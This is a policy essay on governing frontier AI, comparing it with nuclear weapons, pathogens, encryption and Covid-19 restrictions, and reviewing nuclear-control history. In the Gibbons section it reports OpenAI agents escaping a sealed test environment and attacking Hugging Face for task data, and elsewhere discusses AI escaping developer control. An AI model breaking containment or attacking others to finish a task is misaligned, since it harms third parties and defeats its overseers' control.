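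Secrecy causes another problem. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. But they also say that each side's readiness to attack has to be common knowledge, and a government that blames a software bug for its failed project has received no warning. Karl Mueller, in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), adds that a victim who can't identify the attacker can't threaten to retaliate. He also warns that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so they might attack because they fear that a rival is about to gain a weapon that could disarm them, even if no such weapon is possible.

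In the same collection, James Fearon argues that AI probably won't let one nuclear power disarm another, because the defender has too many ways to hide and disperse its weapons and the attacker could never test its plan. Leaders may not believe him, but if they did, they would have less to fear from losing the AI race, and both racing and sabotage would be less urgent.

Perhaps the most serious weakness is the escalation from hacking to bombing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A state would then have to choose between accepting its rival's superintelligence and bombing a nuclear power.

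### Safety help between enemies

Fear of the outcome can also lead rivals to make a race safer without stopping it. Jeffrey Ding studied this in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), using cases in which the United States shared, or tried and failed to share, nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. One such technology is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on these locks during the Cold War, and describes the motive as making a competitor safer to be safer oneself.

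According to Hatz, Ding found that whether one government helped another depended on the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. A government can explain the idea of a lock without revealing much about its bombs. A more complex system requires the two countries' specialists to work closely together, which risks exposing each side's secrets, so governments are much more likely to withhold help.

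Ding's cases support the view only in part. The Americans helped with safety because they feared what might happen to them. But they did so while the arms race went on, so rivals can cooperate on safety well before either is ready to stop. The Americans' fear was also the same whether the device was simple or complex, so fear can't explain why some help was much harder to give.

AI may be closer to the difficult end. RAND worries that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable, and suggests that the United States should perhaps avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk management and incident reporting. RAND also thinks that the experience of talking, even about these modest subjects, can be critical to later cooperation.

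Americans and Chinese have been losing that experience in the nuclear field itself. In 2016 the two governments opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), their rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, and their meeting at the centre in July 2026 was an unofficial dialogue between experts.

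## The view that fear produces excessive restrictions

Critics of restricting AI blame fear for excessive restrictions in 2020, and they expect fear of AI to have the same effect. People who hope that rival powers will stop racing to build AI think this fear could do some good.

People alarmed about AI also compared it with Covid-19. In February 2026, RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* replied to an essay that likened the state of AI to the early moments of the pandemic, objecting that the essay named no mechanism of harm beyond lost jobs. The critics' version of the comparison spread in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports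 that Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable".

In The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), Gary Bauer accused Democrats of exploiting both scares to win elections. Even if that were true, it would not show that either danger was exaggerated. Michael Lind's *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026) makes a more serious case, mostly about law. Lind compares three approaches: relying on existing laws with some changes, letting the industry regulate itself, and writing comprehensive new rules for AI. He prefers the first, and points out that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, both lean that way. He thinks the other two treat AI as one technology when it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security.

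Regulating AI sector by sector has the advantage that the people writing the rules would know the field. But this approach is poorly suited to the danger that worries Hubinger, an AI escaping its developer's control. Such an AI would not belong to any sector, and it might escape during testing, before any hospital or bank had bought it. Khan is right that prosecutors can already charge companies that release dangerous products. But the threat of a penalty is a weak deterrent when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, and it is no deterrent if no court would be left to impose the penalty.

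### The case from Covid-19

A more general argument is that governments get worse at noticing their own mistakes when they are trying to prevent a catastrophe. *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, from the Brownstone Institute, a think tank that opposed lockdowns, argues that this happens because officials can call a failure a necessity, leave other people to bear the consequences, and cite security as a reason for secrecy.

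The fullest scholarly account of such mistakes is *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Macedo and Lee. The book is about the pandemic rather than AI, but it describes all four errors that critics expect fear of AI to produce: worst-case claims, hurried rules, contempt for dissent, and restrictions that last too long. Macedo and Lee summarize their evidence in *How Did We Fare on COVID-19?* (Boston Review).

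The most influential worst-case claim came from epidemiologists at Imperial College London, who predicted in March 2020 that without drastic measures Covid-19 would kill 2.2 million Americans by August. On the same day, Trump advised Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten people. The forecast is hard to judge because it assumed a country would do nothing, and none did. More than a million Americans died despite the restrictions, over a much longer period.

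The COVID-19 restrictions went against years of planning. In 2019, a World Health Organization report advised against closing borders or quarantining exposed people in any circumstances. A Johns Hopkins report that year warned that governments might adopt unproven measures to calm public fear. But within three weeks of 19 March 2020, 43 American governors had ordered people to stay at home.

Scientists who questioned lockdowns met with hostility. In October 2020 three scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting the people most at risk while everyone else lived normally. Francis Collins, who directed the National Institutes of Health, privately called for "a quick and devastating published take down". YouTube had already removed a video in which the Stanford scientist John Ioannidis questioned lockdowns.

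Macedo and Lee found that the length of restrictions depended more on politics than on the state of the epidemic. Stay-at-home orders lasted an average of 73 days under Democratic governors and 28 under Republicans, and most public schools on the West Coast stayed closed until April 2021. Yet the two groups of states had almost the same death rates before vaccines arrived, though critics reject this comparison as too crude.

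### What the critics of the book say

The philosophers of science O'Connor and Weatherall reply that a sound decision can turn out badly. By March 2020, data from a cruise ship suggested that the virus killed more than 1 percent of the people it infected. It had overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy, and China's lockdown seemed to have worked. Officials had some reason to think that the old advice no longer applied to the new disease. This is a good defence of the decisions made in the first few weeks, but O'Connor and Weatherall themselves find the criticism of school closures persuasive.

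The legal scholar Wendy Parmet helped write one of the open letters that Macedo and Lee criticize. In *Reflections and Revisionism* (2026), she accepts that experts made mistakes and finds the efforts by Collins and his colleague Anthony Fauci to quell debate troubling. But she thinks the book exaggerates the experts' power. Governors, most of them Republicans, made the decisions, and by the summer of 2020 most governors were closer to the Declaration's position than to its opponents'. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics, Policy, and Public Health* adds that publications from that summer did describe both the harms and the limited benefits of closing schools.

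Parmet also mentions that Nevada let casinos reopen while its churches stayed shut, and that many states opened bars before schools. Fear of the virus can't explain these choices, but the hospitality industry's influence can. This counts against the view that fear keeps restrictions in place. If AI follows the same pattern, the rules that last will be those that nobody powerful wants to remove, and the leading AI companies have plenty of influence.

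Another difficulty is that a precaution can destroy the evidence that it was needed. If a measure prevents the worst, people may conclude that there was little to fear, which a contributor to Boston Review calls the "preparedness paradox." A critical care physician argues in the same magazine that the restrictions saved lives by delaying infections until people could be vaccinated. Macedo and Lee replied there that the most rigorous studies are consistent with no effect on deaths. But an imprecise study can be consistent with both no effect and a useful one.

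The comparison with AI also has limits. The restrictions of 2020 confined about half the world's population, whereas most proposals for AI would directly bind a small number of companies. The alarm of September 2026 did not immediately produce hurried rules in the United States either. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* reports that when Dario Amodei called for slower development, Trump rejected the idea at once. The argument from Covid-19 is more convincing as a warning about the weeks after an AI disaster, when officials would be under pressure to do something drastic. Kevin Frazier, in Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, wants legislators to limit emergency powers before then.

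### The opposite lesson

The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman draws the opposite lesson from the same pandemic. In September 2026 he recalled how Trump had played down the outbreak on 10 February 2020, about a month before the country locked down. Friedman thinks Covid-19 and the attacks of 11 September 2001 shared "a failure of imagination". Experts had prepared for such events in theory, but few people had pictured them happening. He would rather raise a false alarm than fall victim to a real danger. He wants AI development to slow down until people are sure they can control it.

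Friedman is remembering February 2020, and Macedo and Lee are mostly criticizing what happened from March onwards. Both can be right, since a government can ignore a danger and then panic. They also agree on part of the remedy. Macedo and Lee complain that officials abandoned their plans, and Friedman quotes Eisenhower on the value of planning before a crisis. Better preparation might also have made harsh measures less tempting. The contributor who described the preparedness paradox points out that a lockdown is easier to resist when hospitals have room for more patients.

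Sceptics answer Friedman with a list of predicted disasters that never happened. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes predictions of worldwide famine and a pundit's warning in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. The paper puts the Covid-19 death toll at 7 million in three years. The pandemic warning is a poor example, because 7 million is roughly the number of deaths that governments recorded, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit was not far off, and most people were ignoring the danger at the time. The list also omits warnings that came true.

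### The calculation that both sides share

Both sides can accept the economists' test, on which the expected harm that a restriction prevents (p × r × L) must exceed its cost (C). Dividing both by r × L gives the lowest probability that justifies acting:

p > C / (r × L)

If a restriction costs 1 and would prevent half of a harm of 100, it breaks even when the probability of the harm is 1/50, or 2 percent. A government that acted on many separate dangers at this threshold would respond to a false alarm 49 times out of 50 on average and still break even. This is the best argument for Friedman's preference. But if the probability is 0.5 percent, the same restriction is a waste, because it costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.25. Hubinger's estimate is at least five times the threshold, while someone who thinks extinction claims are fantasy would put the probability far below it.

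A cost of 1 is too low if it covers only the expense of the rules. Friedman himself expects AI to bring breakthroughs in energy and drug discovery. If the restriction also prevents benefits worth 4, its cost is 5 and the threshold rises to 10 percent. A short delay should cost less because most of the benefits would still arrive, although patients who died waiting for a drug would not benefit from it.

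The share of harm prevented is just as uncertain. If a rule removes only a tenth of the danger instead of half, the threshold is again 10 percent, even with the original cost of 1. This partly supports RealClearWorld's complaint about vague warnings. Someone can reasonably fear AI without being able to say how it would kill people, but choosing a rule to prevent those deaths is hard without some idea of how they would happen.

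False alarms can also make the next warning less effective. Friedman's version of the fable leaves out that the villagers stopped listening to the boy. Suppose that after a false alarm people comply only half as well, so that the next restriction prevents a quarter of the harm instead of half. If the next danger has a 10 percent probability and is equally large, the lost protection is worth 2.5. Including that loss raises the threshold for the first alarm from 2 percent to almost 7 percent. But officials also lose trust when they ignore a real danger, for example by offering reassurance shortly before a disaster. And because of the preparedness paradox, people may lose trust even after a justified alarm.

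### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The usual argument for restricting AI early is that a government can lift a needless restriction, but nobody can reverse an extinction. The strength of this argument depends on whether governments actually lift needless restrictions.

Suppose a halt does 1 unit of harm in its first year and 10 in total if it becomes permanent, and that tests during the first year will show whether the danger from AI is real. If it is real, the halt continues and prevents 50 of the 100 units of harm that AI would otherwise do. A government that would lift the halt after reassuring tests should impose it if the probability that the danger is real is above about 2.4 percent. The threshold rises to about 12 percent if there is an even chance that the government fails to lift a needless halt, and to 20 percent if the halt would become permanent whatever the tests showed. So two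 people could agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about a temporary halt, because one of them doesn't believe it would be temporary.

These numbers are invented, and the real probability is the hardest to estimate. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy, and questions whether governments should halt progress because of risks that nobody can quantify.

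A government that doesn't know the probability of harm still has to decide whether to restrict AI. Restriction makes sense if the probability is above the threshold, and otherwise it makes sense to leave AI alone. Officials can at least start with measures whose costs are low enough to justify them on almost anyone's estimate. If a measure costs 0.01 and still prevents half the harm, the threshold falls to 0.02 percent.

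Defending water systems and power grids, which Friedman wants the United States and China to do together, is probably the easiest measure to justify without knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is. It isn't cheap, but it would help against ordinary hackers even if no AI ever escaped anyone's control. GZERO Media doubts that AI will end civilization, but it worries about attacks on ageing software and wants regulation. A halt to frontier AI is much harder to justify this way, because most of its value depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure.

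## The view that AI is too different for these comparisons

Critics who think AI is too different from bombs and viruses for these comparisons disagree about how dangerous it is. Some expect AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons and want governments to do more. Others think officials who have the bomb in mind will try to do too much.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay for the national security site War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) calls for governments to do more. She compares AI with what the US Defense Department calls nuclear "surety", which means keeping weapons safe, secure and under authorized control. Soldiers guard the warheads, and locks prevent unauthorized use. AI companies, by contrast, make money by spreading their models quickly and widely. Gibbons thinks that models as dangerous as some experts claim should have the same protection as warheads, but she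 isn't sure that this is possible. Unlike a warhead, an AI system can break out of containment by itself. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their task.

Gibbons does find the comparison useful for showing how much power a few people hold. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions. But voters elect presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas AI executives answer mainly to investors.

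Daalder, in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, treats private ownership of AI as a reason to copy nuclear control. He asks why AI remains almost unregulated if the people building it believe it could be as dangerous as a bomb. Private ownership may well make control more desirable but less feasible. The American government owned its bomb programme from the start, whereas it would have to impose limits on AI against the wishes of some very rich companies. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two.

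A September 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, which Minval published in Russian, argues that admirers of nuclear control give it too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their early weapons programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland dropped theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and built it. If treaties and inspectors achieved less than people suppose, nuclear history is better evidence for pressure by great powers than for an international AI agency. According to *Norocul se poate epuiza*, Digi24's Romanian account, the essay also argues that AI is harder to control, partly because models are so easy to copy.

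AI Frontiers, one of the critics who fear overreach, argues that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. NIPP (2026), an American think tank on defence policy, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. Yet its case against arms control for AI rests partly on the history of arms control, because it predicts that China would not obey limits on AI and cites Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union under nuclear arms control as precedents. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* replaces the nuclear comparison with another, since it expects artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) to follow the path of earlier information technologies.

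Anyone who thinks nuclear weapons are too different from AI to serve as a precedent at all can't consistently cite the failures of nuclear controls, such as North Korea's success in building a bomb, as evidence that limits on AI would fail.

### Bombs, germs and models

Most critics object to particular similarities, and few reject the comparisons altogether. The table compares nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) on each of these points.

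| | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous pathogens | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Hardly any: a sample and ordinary laboratory equipment, though skill is scarcer | Many thousands of advanced chips to train a model, far fewer to run it |
| Who develops it | Governments | Government, university and company laboratories | Mostly private companies |
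| Civilian value | Large for reactors, almost none for bombs | Large, for research on vaccines and drugs | Potentially very large, in most of the economy |
| Ease of copying | Hard, because every bomb needs new material | Fairly easy for a trained person with a sample, because microbes reproduce | Very easy for anyone who has the model's files |
| Visibility of harm | Unmistakable | Obvious once many people are ill, but the source may stay unclear | Low so far: break-ins and misuse, but no mass deaths |
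| Agreement on the risk | Strong | Strong about epidemics, weaker about which experiments are too dangerous | Weak, even among experts |
| What an inspector could check | Nuclear material, reactors and enrichment plants | Laboratories and their records, though a small culture is easy to hide or destroy | Chips, data centres and their power use, but hardly who holds a copy |

AI is expensive to build, like a nuclear weapon, but spreads easily, like a pathogen. Klyman and Piliero therefore borrow from biology as well. They suggest that companies assess a model's risks in secure facilities before releasing it, as scientists do before experiments that could make a lethal germ more dangerous. They also want laboratories of concern to be sorted into tiers. But they acknowledge that the treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection agency, so biology offers little help with enforcement.

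Civilian value has caused the most argument. Klyman and Piliero see a sharp division between peaceful and military nuclear work, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium and without anyone extracting plutonium from its spent fuel. The United States has therefore been able to make nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. AI has no such division, since a system that helps chemists find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

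Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), disputes the idea that nuclear technology came with a ready-made line in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line lay. Governments had to negotiate it, and they adopted the safeguards they could agree on, even when others would have been harder to evade. The lack of a ready-made line for AI is therefore a weaker objection to the comparison than it seems.

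Nuclear negotiators could negotiate a limit on uranium enrichment, and inspectors could test samples against that limit. The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on the computation used in training, which would need constant revision as algorithms improved.

### Chips in place of uranium

Many proposals for controlling AI rely on the similarity between chips and uranium. As Hatz reports, Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that chips give governments a means of controlling AI that data and algorithms do not, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. Ownership of chips is also concentrated, with American firms controlling roughly 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese firms around 10 percent, according to another article in Foreign Affairs.

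Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", is named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that agreed not to make weapons from it. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and keep chips from countries that stayed out. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed something closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His plan would allow only countries with good enough domestic rules to own powerful chips.

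The comparison with nuclear weapons fails at several points. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden chips are harder to find than hidden plutonium. They also have many harmless uses, so restricting them interferes with much more of the economy than restricting plutonium does.

The computation needed for a given level of AI ability also keeps falling, and Barnett's lowest estimate was that it falls threefold each year. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb. Physics keeps that figure fairly stable, so inspectors have been able to plan around it for decades. If it fell threefold each year, about 8 kilograms would be enough next year and less than one kilogram in three years, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller amounts.

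The comparison with nuclear weapons fails most seriously after training. A finished model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, which fit on ordinary storage drives. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that releasing the weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Klyman and Piliero add that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further, and that many models one generation behind the best are free to download.

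Hatz also reports a more hopeful study by Mauricio Baker, who examined how the nuclear powers checked on each other. Baker thought checking on AI might become no harder than what nuclear inspectors had managed, if governments focused on chips and developed the methods early. This is compatible with the worry about weights, because checks on chips are meant to catch large projects under way. They could plausibly slow the training of the most powerful models for some years, but they are a poor way to keep a model from spreading once someone has released or stolen it, which is what nonproliferation would require.

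### Choosing a different precedent

If the nuclear model fits only part of the problem, another technology might fit the rest. In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. He asked how much harm each could do, how much it cost to enter the field, and whether it involved anything physical that governments could control.

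Vermeer thinks the nuclear model would suit AI that could do broad harm, takes great resources to build and depends on equipment governments can monitor. That model would also require agreement about the danger, and he doubts that speculative risks can produce it. If AI turned out to pose minimal risks, the right model would be the internet, whose early development the American government paid for before deliberately leaving its standards to private engineers. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers the example of genetic engineering, in which scientists raised the alarm themselves, and trusted scientific bodies then turned their shared norms into rules.

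Encryption is mostly a cautionary precedent for restricting AI. Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside the American government needed strong codes. Then academics invented methods that suited commercial use, and the National Security Agency tried to stop the public funding of their research. After bad publicity and hearings in Congress, the agency talked to universities in 1979, and they agreed to a limited security review. For about two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the strong ones.

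The agreement broke down when banks, hospitals and online shops began to need strong encryption too. After a critical report by the National Academies in 1996, new legislation and a series of free-speech cases, the government dropped most of the controls within a few years. Vermeer thinks the controls slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but the people security agencies worried about most could still get it. There is some evidence that American software companies lost business abroad. The controls also encouraged engineers to build weak options into their standards, and researchers found a resulting flaw in emergency services' radios as late as 2023.

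The controls on encryption are an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who wants to stop people from sharing AI models, since model weights are also information that people can copy, and American courts might protect their publication as speech. The controls also fit the pattern among technologies that people gave up, because they lasted while few people expected to profit from encryption.

Vermeer's conditions are sensible, but a single AI model can meet different ones at different times. Training a frontier model is expensive and takes a great many chips, so it meets the conditions for nuclear-style governance. If somebody then publishes the weights, the model becomes cheap and widely available, and the case for governing it like genetic engineering is stronger. A government that accepts Vermeer's analysis would therefore have to apply strict controls before release, because afterwards it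 could rely on little more than norms.

Vermeer advises policymakers to watch how AI develops and apply the lessons that fit. His own account of the internet's history shows the trouble with waiting. Engineers can change a new technology's design cheaply, but nobody can yet see the harm it will do, and by the time people can, changing the design is expensive.

### What can be learned from a poor likeness

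Sophia Hatz replies to the critics that comparing two things can be useful even when they are not much alike. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and added others from their reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She dropped those that did not examine a nuclear case in enough depth or made no recommendation for AI.

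The remaining 43 works deal with four problems: how a powerful technology and its first rules emerge, how rival states compete over it, what international institutions could do, and how a government can make it safe at home. Hatz found that they use nuclear history to supply concepts, warn against mistakes and widen the range of policies people will discuss.

Hatz included only work that makes recommendations, which biases her review towards finding the comparison useful. She would have left out a writer who looked at nuclear history, decided that it had nothing to teach and stopped there. The review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but not of how often it helps. Whether any of these uses can support a claim about feasibility is a separate question.

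Hendrycks and colleagues use deterrence theory to describe clearly how states might threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. But the theory alone can't show whether such threats would work, because that depends on facts about spying and data centres.

A precedent is even weaker evidence when it only widens the range of policies people consider. Between 1944 and 1951, influential people seriously proposed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body, though no such body ever took over the work. Researchers now cite these proposals to argue that similar ideas about AI deserve consideration. The episode shows that a shock can get a radical plan onto the agenda, but not that governments will adopt it, comply with it and keep it in force.

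Warnings can support a claim about feasibility because the differences between two cases sometimes make a warning stronger. If inspectors struggled to keep track of uranium, which is heavy and radioactive, they will probably struggle more with software. Toby Ord's 2022 study of the Manhattan Project, which Hatz reviews, offers one such warning. Soviet spies got secrets out of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, despite its military security. Ord concludes that a leading AI team could not count on a lead over its rivals long enough to finish its safety work. The argument holds as long as AI secrets are at least as hard to keep as bomb secrets were. But such a warning counts against only one method, and another restriction might still work.

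Anyone who cites an earlier restriction to argue that one on AI would succeed still has to show that the two cases share whatever made the earlier one succeed. Domestic safety rules may be the precedent that best meets this test. Some of the works that Hatz reviewed propose requiring AI developers to show that certain risks stay below a set limit, a principle taken from modern nuclear safety regulation. Such rules work largely because a government has authority over companies on its own territory, which include AI companies, and doesn't need a foreign rival to agree first.

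LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also want governments to regulate AI at home before they aim for international frameworks, though they think domestic regulation is both harder and more urgent. Domestic rules would not stop a company abroad from going ahead, and a government that fears falling behind may choose not to use its authority.

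## Why control of nuclear weapons failed first and partly succeeded later

Domestic rules alone could not have controlled nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its nuclear plants, and eventually its bombs, to an international body, but the Soviet Union refused. By the end of 1987, the two countries had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the open air, keep them from other states and destroy a whole class of their own missiles.

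RAND attributes the later, partial success to the superpowers having become able to destroy each other. Others blame the failure of 1946 on clumsy diplomacy, unequal terms, or the difficulty of checking a rival without learning secrets that would help in an attack. If fear matters most, we would expect rivals to reach agreements once both are afraid, whatever the agreements limit. If checking matters most, we would expect them to limit only what they can check. If the 1946 plan failed because of clumsy diplomacy, better diplomats could have saved it.

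### Szilard's pact of silence

The earliest attempt to control nuclear weapons was a pact among scientists that Leo Szilard proposed in 1935. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began in 1933 to think about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off the next. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Under his proposed pact, physicists would show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that people would think this premature until it was too late. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

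At the end of 1938, scientists discovered that uranium atoms can split. A bomb might be possible if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, and Szilard wanted to keep Germany from learning whether it did. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), which draws on letters and interviews, reports that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's request for secrecy with "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

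Fermi nevertheless went along with the majority in March 1939 and agreed to delay his team's paper. British physicists expected their main journals to cooperate, and the editor of the leading American journal joined the effort to hold back publication. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the American government's official account, credits this effort to a small group of foreign-born physicists, because their American-born colleagues were so unused to thinking of their science as a weapon. It includes Fermi in the group, which overstates his support for the delay.

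Only the French had not joined the pact. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had already published the finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and was about to publish an estimate of how many. Joliot believed in open science and expected nuclear power stations to come long before bombs. His team doubted that everyone would keep such an unprecedented pact, and as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting it. If others broke it, the French would lose the credit and perhaps their funding. A mistaken news report had also convinced them that Americans were already publishing similar results. They refused, and their estimate appeared on 22 April. Physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, then alerted their governments, and official research began.

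Szilard's second attempt to keep uranium research secret worked. In June 1940, as France was falling, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on uranium before publication. His committee passed sensitive papers privately to a few researchers and promised to publish them later with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit. Szilard had already got Fermi's team to hold back a measurement showing that carbon could make a reactor work. German physicists got the same measurement wrong later that year, so they turned to a rare form of hydrogen instead and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

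Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions, which nobody had independently checked. She found that Szilard probably slowed the German project, though this may have mattered little because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. She also doubts that the warning he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt sped up the American bomb. The warning led to a government committee, but the later acceleration seems to have had other causes.

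The pact not to publish failed when physicists disagreed about the danger and each expected someone else to publish. It held a year later, when the danger was clear and Breit had found a way to protect physicists' careers. But the physicists who withheld their work in 1940 were all on the same side, and several went on to build the bomb. The episode is therefore a precedent for keeping a dangerous technology from an enemy, but it offers much less evidence about whether enemies can agree not to build it.

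### The American offer

In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate over its control. He left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made a good impression, but the president had begun to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

The most detailed American proposal came in March 1946 from five consultants to the State Department: Oppenheimer, three businessmen, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work. It started from the view that neither defences nor secrecy could protect the United States for long, since scientists everywhere knew the basic physics.

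The consultants did not think inspectors could enforce a simple promise to use uranium peacefully, because they would have to work out what each mine was really for. The consultants proposed instead that only an international Atomic Development Authority could mine uranium, so that any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner's intentions. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and would own the refineries, the large reactors that make plutonium and the plants that enrich uranium.

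Universities and companies could still run small research reactors, and later power stations, with fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants wrongly believed that the Authority could "denature" this fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it. The Authority would study nuclear explosives itself, to be the first to know if some new material became dangerous. It would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have too great an advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil.

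The United States would give up its position in stages. It would first reveal enough science for other governments to judge the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this disclosure might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The Authority would then take over raw materials and later the factories. It would learn how to build a bomb only at the end. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

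President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote parts of the proposal. On 14 June 1946, he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the earlier report had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, and he wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to escape it. He also left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

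Baruch's plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets' only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their uranium and of their progress on a bomb. He argued that the plan asked them to give up both before the United States, still holding its bombs, decided whether to go on with it.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed banning nuclear weapons first and destroying all existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators. The United States, the only country with bombs, would have disarmed before anyone could be confident that other countries were not building them. Historians doubt that Moscow expected the Americans to accept.

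In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. No plan could work without the Soviet Union, so its abstention effectively blocked this one.

### Why it was thinkable and why it failed

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives several reasons why such a radical plan became official American policy. The bomb had frightened both the public and officials, who expected the next big war to destroy whole cities. The Second World War had just discredited ordinary politics, and governments were already founding new international institutions. Atomic scientists, who had enormous prestige, organized to support the plan. Some of the support was calculating, however. Secretary of State James Byrnes turned to cooperation after finding that the bomb gave him little leverage over the Soviets.

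Zaidi and Dafoe find many blunders. Baruch made removing the UN veto his central demand, although it hardly mattered, because the only realistic response to a great power that broke the treaty would have been war, and no country needed a UN vote for that. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project and opposed sharing it, approved Smyth's official account because he wanted to set limits on what scientists could say, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. American scientists spent much of 1946 fighting over the domestic law on nuclear secrecy and control, which left them less time for the international plan.

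But Zaidi and Dafoe don't think better diplomacy would have saved it. Stalin had been fully committed to building his own bomb since August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. He does not seem to have feared the bomb's effects or an arms race. This part of their account is less certain than the rest, because historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

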